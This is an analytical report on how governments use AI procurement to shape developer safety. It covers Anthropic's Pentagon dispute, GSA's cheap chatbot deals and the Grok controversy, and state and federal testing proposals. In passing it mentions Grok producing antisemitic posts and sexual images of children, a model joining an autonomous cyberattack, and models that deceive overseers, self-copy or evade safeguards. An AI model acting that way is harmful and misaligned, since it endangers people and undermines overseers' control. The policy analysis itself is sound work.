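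On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation remains in force.

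### The argument for each side

The Pentagon argues that a commander must know before an operation that the equipment will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can object to its use. In its view, a private supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes over part of a decision for which elected officials are accountable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such restrictions create when the military depends on the supplier.

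Officials could also point to Michael's testimony that Anthropic's leaders told him in December the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A supplier that raises doubts about one mission might train its next model to refuse a similar one, and the military might not notice in testing. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

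Anthropic's case starts with its conclusion, from training and testing Claude, that the model could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

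Anthropic also denies that it wanted a veto over operations. It told the department it did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that states its terms openly and offers to leave is acting as a supplier should. If the government can respond by labeling it a threat to national security, other suppliers will have to consider that punishment whenever they negotiate.

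The dispute seems to have been about who would decide on uses if the technology or the Pentagon's plans changed, rather than about a use already planned. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely constrained the military, and accepting the Pentagon's term would have changed little in the short run.

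The Pentagon has a good argument for buying a different model. An army can reasonably refuse to rely on a supplier that might have to approve exceptions by telephone, and it has long experience judging whether weapons are reliable enough. The Pentagon's argument for the designation is weaker, because it could have ended its agreement and told contractors to leave Claude out of what they sell to the military. In court, the government said its ordinary powers were inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules already provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

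### What refusal cost Anthropic

The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year. At the illustrative 50% profit margin used earlier, Anthropic stood to lose up to $50 million a year in profit by giving it up. Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor put far more money at risk.

In a court declaration, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department by 50 to 100 percent. It put the total loss of 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the profit at stake was $1 billion or more at the same margin, about twenty times what the agreement was worth. Even if Anthropic had thought Hegseth had only a one-in-four chance of being able to carry out the threat, its expected loss would have been $250 million in profit.

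Those billions are a forecast of what would happen if the measures stood. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. The losses that Lin describes are real but much smaller:

- One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.
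- More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. Lin does not say how many left.
- Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, without naming the companies.
- The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off Claude within days. GSA ended the agreement that had made it available across all three branches of government, according to Anthropic's complaint, which *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces.

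The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the broadest measures, which had been in force for less than a month. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It considered only the narrower of the two sets of restrictions, so the two courts were weighing different losses. Lin's ruling gives no separate figure for the designation that survives, but the designation must cost Anthropic much less than a ban on dealing with every military contractor would have.

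The exclusion burdened the Pentagon too. It gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, and Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it during that time. If the Pentagon could easily have done without Claude, it would not have needed months of further help from a company it had called a danger.

### What the pressure changed

Anthropic still has not accepted the any-lawful-use term. It agreed to give up most of its other military restrictions during ordinary negotiations, before Hegseth made any threats. It has kept the remaining two despite the ultimatum and the designation.

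Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain with the earlier formula if C, the cost of complying, includes only money, because deleting two sentences from a usage policy costs nothing. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have feared losing staff or customers who cared about the limits, and it may have doubted that Hegseth's broadest threat was legal, which would lower q, the chance of enforcement. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic turned down a customer that had put perhaps a billion dollars of Anthropic's profit at risk. Buyers who want a developer to add a safety practice should expect similar resistance if the practice conflicts with something the developer's leaders care about deeply.

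The Pentagon had more success with other suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the department within hours of the February announcements (WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Hegseth's January directive required any-lawful-use language in such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted some version of it. OpenAI and the department also allegedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was judging a competitor's deal. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they had given him little trouble, but he was negotiating when he said it.

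Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but their employers did not refuse the Pentagon's business. A single developer's restriction protects few people if the customer can buy a comparable model without it. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of certain uses but did not prevent the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model.

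A buyer can more easily press a developer to remove a restriction than to add a safety practice. The Pentagon could state its demand in a few words and check compliance by reading the contract. It did not need auditors, as the cybersecurity programme it suspended that July did, and the supplier needed no new staff or equipment. A buyer who wanted proof that a developer had tested its models for weapons risks would have to solve the problems of measurement and expertise that the Pentagon avoided.

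Anthropic could have given in by changing the terms for Claude Gov alone, but the punishment for refusing reached customers who had nothing to do with the military. A buyer could rarely affect a supplier's other customers this way through its own contracts. Hegseth tried to do so by using his authority as a government official, and Lin blocked the most far-reaching part.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling still gives the Pentagon more leverage over the next supplier. A developer that wants to restrict military use now risks losing its own contract and being lawfully excluded from the department's supply chain, including contractors' work for the department. The ruling could in principle also help a secretary who wanted stricter safety. If a developer's motive is irrelevant, careless security that let an outsider tamper with its models might also qualify it as a supply chain risk.

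## Near-free federal AI deals and the purchase of Grok

Since August 2025, federal agencies have been able to buy chatbots from the leading AI developers for a dollar or less. The deals are part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates one price with each technology company for the whole government. When GSA announced a later deal, Laura Stanton of its purchasing service said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase.

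A buyer that pays so little has hardly any money to withhold, but it can still refuse to offer a product. GSA had to decide whether to offer Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The prices

OpenAI's deal came first, on August 6, 2025 (GSA (2025)), and Anthropic's followed six days later (GSA (2025)). xAI signed on September 25 for what GSA (2025) called the lowest price and longest term so far, and promised engineers to help agencies set Grok up. The last column of the table comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on November 25, 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

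| Developer | Product | First price | First term | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | August 2025 to September 2026 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | August 2025 to October 2026, with extensions | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Due to end in September 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
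| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | September 2025 to March 2027 | Same price and end date |

ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users therefore saved $190,999 by paying $1 in total. *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) describes Anthropic's $1 price as per user, but even at that rate, covering 3.5 million federal employees would cost only $3.5 million.

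Under the newer deals, agencies pay by the token, a small chunk of text that developers use to measure usage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can cut its spending at any time, but its bills are harder to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that agencies had come to depend on the promotional prices.

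### How much federal money is at stake

Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon produced some of the few public figures on what a developer earns from the government. In March 2026, the head of its public-sector business expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That was about 0.8 percent of the company's total revenue, which was then running at more than $19 billion a year (Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef as annual revenue surges* (2026)). Anthropic also told the court that "hundreds of millions" of dollars in 2026 revenue from defence work alone was at risk. If that meant $500 million, the share would be 2.6 percent.

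Federal business was therefore probably between 1 and 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. The company had no reason to choose low numbers, because it was trying to persuade a judge that its losses were serious. The share may have changed since. By October 2026, use of Claude in civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), but the extra use brought in little money while the $1 price lasted.

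Selling a chatbot licence to every federal employee would not greatly increase a leading developer's revenue. At the old $191 price, licences for all 3.5 million employees would bring in about $670 million a year, or 3.5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that March.

xAI is smaller. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI division, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, as *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. If it ran for two years, as Anthropic's did, and the Pentagon spent all of it, the contract would bring in about 3 percent of the division's 2025 revenue each year. Anthropic has meanwhile agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its data centres, so xAI's parent company stands to earn about 150 times as much from a competitor as from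 this contract.

The OneGov deal for Grok earns xAI almost nothing. If 400 agencies signed up (an illustrative number), xAI would receive $168. At the 50% margin and one-in-four chance of enforcement used earlier, the threat of losing that revenue would justify spending $21 on safety.

### What suppliers get for a dollar

The developers obviously wanted something other than the dollar. They could hope to sell agencies full-price usage once employees were used to the product. GSA estimates that OneGov's AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. Agencies would have bought much less at normal prices, so the suppliers gave up less revenue than that, but judging by the figure, they seem to value federal customers highly.

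The deals may also have made security approval easier. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported in August 2025 that GSA was considering giving participating companies a faster route through FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services.

A supplier's standing with the government can also affect its private sales. Anthropic's public-sector head told the court that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk had a "real but incalculable effect" on sales to other customers. Dropping a product from GSA's catalogue is a much milder step and could not do as much damage, but a bank considering that product might well ask why GSA had dropped it.

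GSA therefore had some bargaining power even though it paid almost nothing, and it seems to have used most of that power to get a low price. A supplier willing to give away a $191 product might have agreed to an independent audit in exchange for a smaller discount. OpenAI's second deal includes protection against other customers getting a better price, data on how much agencies use the product, and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). It also includes GSA's terms for protecting government data, but none of these four provisions is a developer safety practice.

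The low prices also made testing a model expensive relative to licensing it. GSA's USAi test platform used to be free, but Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reports that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. An agency will therefore almost certainly pay more to test several models than to license Grok.

### GSA drops Grok, then offers it again

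xAI was apparently close to a deal of its own by summer 2025. GSA staff met the company on June 4, and a version of its service agreement was marked as approved by GSA on June 26. In July, after xAI changed its instructions, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update.

GSA's leaders then abruptly dropped Grok from their planned offering, according to emails and insiders that Wired consulted (Belanger, 2025, *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*). Two sources told Wired they believed the antisemitic posts were the reason. GSA never confirmed this. It told FedScoop that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination". Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said his team approved models that passed a set of tests, and that a safety board would review the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

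Grok was back in the catalogue by the end of August. According to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, Wired obtained an internal email in which GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok restored as soon as possible. That month, more than 370,000 Grok conversations had appeared in public search results, some containing instructions for assassination.

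GSA's safety team finished reviewing Grok 4 before the September deal and found it suitable under the agency's guidelines (Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*). The White House had asked for Grok before the deal, so it is hard to know whether a bad result would have stopped the purchase.

### Requests to suspend it

On August 28, 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB to block Grok, which they said was biased and had not had enough safety testing (Axios (2025)). The groups, led by the consumer organisation Public Citizen, wrote again in October after GSA signed the deal. They said OMB answered neither letter, according to *Group Asks Federal Agency to Halt Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*.

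Starting in December, Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on X. Researchers estimated that it made more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. State attorneys general and allied governments opened investigations. Nearly all the victims were not party to any federal contract. xAI limited its image tools to paying customers in January.

The groups' third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies had approved it, and publish all the safety tests. It argued that OMB's memos require agencies to stop using AI when they cannot adequately reduce its risks. Notice & Comment published a similar argument.

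The legal argument is weaker than the moral one. The main risk rules in those memos cover an agency's own high-impact uses, so an agency that summarises documents with Grok could reply that images on X are unrelated to its work. The executive order on truthful and neutral AI fits better because it concerns the model itself, but OMB let agencies leave existing contracts such as xAI's unchanged.

### Warnings from inside the government

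According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), a GSA team sent the agency's top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team found that the failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra filters, Grok too readily did what users asked. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* reports that the warnings reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA.

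Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", meaning in the catalogue. GSA was therefore selling Grok to agencies but had not yet let them try it on USAi, its own test platform, largely because of safety concerns. Staff had added xAI's logo to the site as instructed, but the only models available there were still from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

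Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly over concerns about weak guardrails and too little red-teaming by xAI. In November 2024, a classified National Security Agency review found security problems in Grok that it did not find in other models, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. The Journal attributes most of these details to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

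The Pentagon still agreed that month to use Grok in classified systems. xAI had accepted the any-lawful-use term, and the same week Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic for refusing it. Grok was not obviously the better product. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal he did not consider Grok and Claude peers in performance.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found, and what testing it had done (Warren, 2026). She requested answers by March 30.

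### Where agencies use Grok now

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns how securely the system stores data, so it gives little reassurance about what Grok will help a user do.

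Civilian agencies can still buy Grok for 42 cents. Grok may also help run America.gov, the government's new AI website, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) bases this claim on a social media post that Musk shared.

Officials have given several reasons for going ahead. GSA wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and at low cost. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wanted a range of American models and did not want to depend on one supplier. Some officials also found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games. Musk said at the signing that xAI's models would help the government "innovate faster".

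Having several suppliers helps safety only if the government is prepared to drop one of them over safety.

### What the safety failures cost xAI

The antisemitic posts apparently kept xAI out of GSA's first round of deals and delayed its deal by several weeks. Staff concerns kept Grok off USAi for at least six months after that platform's launch. Grok also lost some potential users in the Pentagon because of the NSA's findings. Safety and security problems therefore influenced federal purchasing, mostly where the people who ran the tests also controlled access. Neither GSA nor the Pentagon ended a contract because of these problems, even after the images of children.

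xAI did make some changes, such as restricting its image tools, but there is no sign that federal purchasing caused them. Investigators in several states and countries were already looking into the images, and they could threaten penalties much larger than the loss of a 42-cent sale.

Another company with Grok's record might have fared worse, because Musk had been a senior White House adviser and the White House intervened for his product. But the government has been forgiving towards other suppliers too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

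Even a government determined to reject unsafe models would have had trouble choosing a replacement. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, in November 2026, GAO found all four models had produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. If GSA had barred every model that failed this test, it would have lost all four developers in the table. It could instead compare how often each model gives dangerous help and favour the safer ones, or set a deadline for all of them to improve.

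## California's vendor certification and proposals to require safety testing before sale

On March 30, 2026, about four weeks after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which directs the state to ask more of its AI suppliers. The order describes procurement as one of the most powerful tools governments have to "shape market behavior".

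Newsom gave the state's departments of General Services and Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. Companies seeking state business would "attest to and explain" their policies for preventing misuse of their technology. The departments had to cover at least three subjects:

- Illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
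- Harmful bias, including a lack of governance to reduce it.
- Violations of civil rights and liberties, such as free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

The condition on illegal content would protect outsiders more than anything in OMB's current memos. It could help people such as the women and children in Grok's sexualised images, because the order refers to misuse of a company's "technologies", not only the version it sells to the state. If the departments kept that wording, a supplier might have to explain the safeguards on its public image generator too. The list is open-ended, so the departments could have added weapons risks, but Newsom did not ask them to.

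California's certifications would really be attestations, because suppliers would describe their own safeguards and no outside body would have to check them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a company that misrepresents its safeguards could face claims under existing fraud laws. That discourages lying, but the order sets no minimum standard, so a company could honestly describe a weak policy and perhaps still qualify.

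Newsom also asked for ways to bar companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If the state then gave such a company a contract, a competitor could protest the award, according to Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). A losing bidder has a much stronger reason to pursue the matter than a busy purchasing officer does.

The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply chain designations. If the officer finds one improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from the designated company. According to Ropes & Gray, many people saw this as a response to the Anthropic dispute, although the word "new" may exclude a designation the Pentagon had already made. That designation did not bar states from buying Claude for their own use, so the guidance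 would mainly reassure nervous officials.

*Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, adds that the order does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts. A supplier with several years left on its contract could ignore the new certification until renewal.

### After the July deadline

The 120 days ended on July 28. The departments do not appear to have published their recommendations, and there is no public sign that any solicitation requires the new certification.

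*California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026), by the data company NationGraph, counts nine AI-related requests for proposals in California in the 30 days to August 27, about three times the monthly average. It credits the increase to new certification standards but cites no document that contains them. The four buyers it names are a city housing authority, a city building department, a county sanitation agency and a city police force, but Newsom's order directs state departments. California also had 17 such requests in July 2025, eight months before the order. The increase is therefore poor evidence that the certification exists, let alone that it has changed what suppliers do.

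Newsom's next order on AI safety relied on legislation instead. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, refers to the March order in its preamble but does not mention the certifications. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed laws that created standards for AI auditors and a system for approving independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. The September order gives officials until May 1, 2027, to publish the rules for organisations seeking approval. In it, Newsom also asked for advice on placing these reviewers inside the largest developers' offices and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

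The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are much stronger than the March certifications and would apply even to developers that don't want to sell to the state. California is unusually well placed to impose them because 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there.

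California could still build a purchasing condition on the new laws. Once the state has approved some independent reviewers, its departments could require a reviewer's report instead of a supplier's own statement.

How much that would achieve depends on what California spends on AI. Pillsbury calls the state one of the largest buyers of technology services in the world but gives no figure. California's economy is the fourth largest in the world, but its size is a poor guide to what a developer would lose by refusing, and even a government's total purchasing can be. The US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, but only $3.3 billion, or about 0.4 percent, went to AI in 2022, according to figures collected in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024). Even a small state contract would justify signing an attestation, but by the earlier calculation, a developer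 would need about $8 million of annual state business to justify a $1 million audit.

### Making a test a condition of federal sale

Several federal proposals would require more than a supplier's description of its own policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which the advocacy group sent to President Trump on May 11, recommends making federal contracts conditional on the developer completing a pre-release safety evaluation and receiving "a greenlight for release".

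The group would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year, or that earns at least $500 million a year from AI. It prefers to set the threshold by company because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software and computing power around it, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be outdated. Evaluators would test for hacking ability and, at a minimum, for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group also suggests testing whether models deceive their overseers or can copy themselves.

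The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would develop the methods and advise on the technical work. The letter does not specify who would approve a release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so testing would probably add little burden for them. The approval requirement could be a much greater burden, since a developer with a bad result would have to fix the model or give up federal sales. Because the approval would apply to the model's release, the developer could not meet the requirement by building a safer version only for the government.

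OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker condition. It recommends that agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. The developer would not have to pass the evaluation. CAISI would recommend improvements but could not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. A model with alarming results could therefore remain on sale to the government, though an agency that read the findings might choose another model.

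OpenAI's proposal would partly solve the problem of resellers, because a software company that builds on another developer's model would only have to check whether the model had been evaluated. It would not have to persuade the developer to sign anything.

Schoemaker, a US Air Force major, wrote his paper as a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group. He wants the government to sort AI systems by risk and audit only the riskier ones. He objects that the rules of the time treated an AI-guided sorting arm on an assembly line the same as an AI-guided missile seeker. Under his proposal, outside auditors would check whether a supplier follows risk-management standards, but officials would make the final decision.

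Schoemaker draws on the Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. When the Pentagon proposed outside audits, Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private auditors would in effect decide who could bid. Schoemaker prefers the government's approach to cloud services, where an outside auditor writes a report and an official decides whether to approve the product. He thinks this would suit AI because the auditor could examine a single product instead of a whole company.

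That makes the audit cheaper, but like GSA's automated tests, it could miss how a developer protects its model weights or decides when to release a model. Sorting by use has a similar drawback, because a chatbot that summarises meetings would probably count as low-risk even if the same model could help someone else make a biological weapon. The developer-based threshold in the letter to Trump avoids this problem.

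### Reports to the Pentagon

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that focuses on reporting. Under its terms, as described in Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), the Pentagon would have 180 days to write binding reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. These contractors would disclose their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

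Developers would also have to report thefts of model weights and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. A developer could delay the second kind of report by taking longer to decide whether a problem was material, but it would have to be careful because it would soon have to certify its records again.

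The bill goes further than the voluntary guidance Jackson proposed in the House, and it resembles a bill Gillibrand introduced in June. According to Defense One (2026), the earlier bill also set deadlines of three days for reporting security breaches and seven for reporting concerning behaviour. Banks told Vincent that reporting would give the Pentagon the visibility it needs to stop insider threats.

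Incident reporting and secure weights are developer safety practices, so this bill comes closer than any current federal purchasing rule to covering what outsiders need. But it would not require any particular test, so a developer that tests less would have less to report, as with GSA's notices about weaker guardrails. The Pentagon could also learn only about companies it buys from, which no longer include Anthropic. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

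### The June order

On June 2, the day OpenAI published its proposal, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns.

President Trump's executive order on AI gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before its wider release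 (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The table compares this order with California's and with the federal proposals.

| Plan | What it covers | Who checks | Which companies or systems | How binding |
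|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's March order | Policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights | The supplier attests | Companies seeking state contracts | The state may adopt it |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Hacking and weapons abilities, at least | Federal evaluators, with CAISI's advice | Developers above the spending or revenue threshold | No greenlight, no federal contract |
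| OpenAI | Severe risks, with safeguards in place | CAISI or another recognised evaluator | Frontier models | No sale for sensitive uses without an evaluation, but no pass mark |
| Schoemaker | Compliance with risk-management standards | Outside auditors, with officials deciding | Higher-risk AI systems | Condition of the contract |
| Senate bill | Security, incidents and dangerous behaviour | The developer reports and certifies | AI contractors with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more | Mandatory reporting |
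| June federal order | Hacking ability | Federal agencies | Models above a classified threshold | Voluntary |

The June order is already in force, and access before release gives officials a chance to find a problem while the developer can still fix it. But its tests concentrate on cyberattacks, and federal contracts do not depend on taking part, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test and keep selling.

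### Objections to a stronger condition

For the largest companies, cost is the easiest objection to answer. A developer that just reached the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue on a $5 million evaluation, a price in line with the earlier estimate for continuous auditing. The burden could be heavier for a young company that spends $100 million on training but has few customers. Gogia, an analyst quoted by longform.social, raises a related concern about OpenAI's proposal, saying that rules with a lot of compliance work favour the largest developers, who help write the thresholds and audit templates that everyone else must use.

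Delay is a bigger problem. Even if a developer were certain to lose its federal business by not waiting for approval, it should wait only if the delay would cost it less than that business is worth. If the business makes up 3 percent of its revenue, near the top of the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a month's wait might be worthwhile while the old model is still selling well, but probably not if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

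OpenAI would address delays by setting a legal deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from a slow agency, but an administration could weaken the condition by leaving CAISI short of staff. The Pentagon's shortage of cybersecurity assessors suggests that this could also happen unintentionally.

A demanding test might also leave the government with too few suppliers, as GAO's November test of four leading models suggested. Schoemaker recounts that the Pentagon met similar resistance over cybersecurity and cut the number of companies that would need outside audits from 221,286 to 78,085. He proposes saving audits for the riskiest systems. Pillsbury acknowledges that California's certification could keep some companies out, but argues that companies that meet it could gain an advantage over competitors. That seems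 plausible if buyers trust the certification, though it is harder to expect them to trust a statement a company wrote itself.

State and federal terms could also conflict. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that a company could satisfy California by describing how it reduces bias, only for federal officials to treat the same measures as ideological bias. The firm also notes that California asks about governance and safeguards without prescribing answers, so a developer may be able to satisfy both buyers with the same model. Ropes & Gray thinks California's conditions are relatively safe from being overridden by federal law. The White House's proposal to override state AI laws, published ten days before Newsom's order, would have left states in charge of their own AI purchases.

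The danger of political misuse is the hardest to remove. A government that excluded one developer over contract terms could withhold safety approval to punish another, and its technical reasons might be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes barring reviewers whose agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. The government would publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details, and GAO could audit the process. The group also wants Congress to write the system into law so that a later president could not easily reverse it.

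These protections would have kept Pentagon staff from reviewing Anthropic's models during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. They would have offered less protection against Trump's instruction that every agency stop using Claude, because it came from above the reviewers. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, so officials would have less power to abuse, but developers would also have less reason to fix the problems CAISI finds.

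Americans for Responsible Innovation has a good reply, which is that officials may already have this power without written rules. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August, the group says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, published tests and a right to see the results would protect developers from political pressure better than the voluntary system does.

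## The European Union's model contract clauses for AI

A European city that wants to buy AI can download a set of standard clauses, the model contractual clauses for AI (MCC-AI), and attach them to its purchase agreement instead of writing its own terms. The clauses are much more detailed than California's certification and overlap heavily with the EU AI Act.

Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken drafted the first version while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. His *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) adapted terms that the city of Amsterdam had written in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. A network of public buyers and other experts, supported by the European Commission, released the draft in September 2023 for public bodies to try out. In March 2025 the network updated the clauses to match the final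 law. *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* (Public Buyers Community, 2025) includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary on how to use them.

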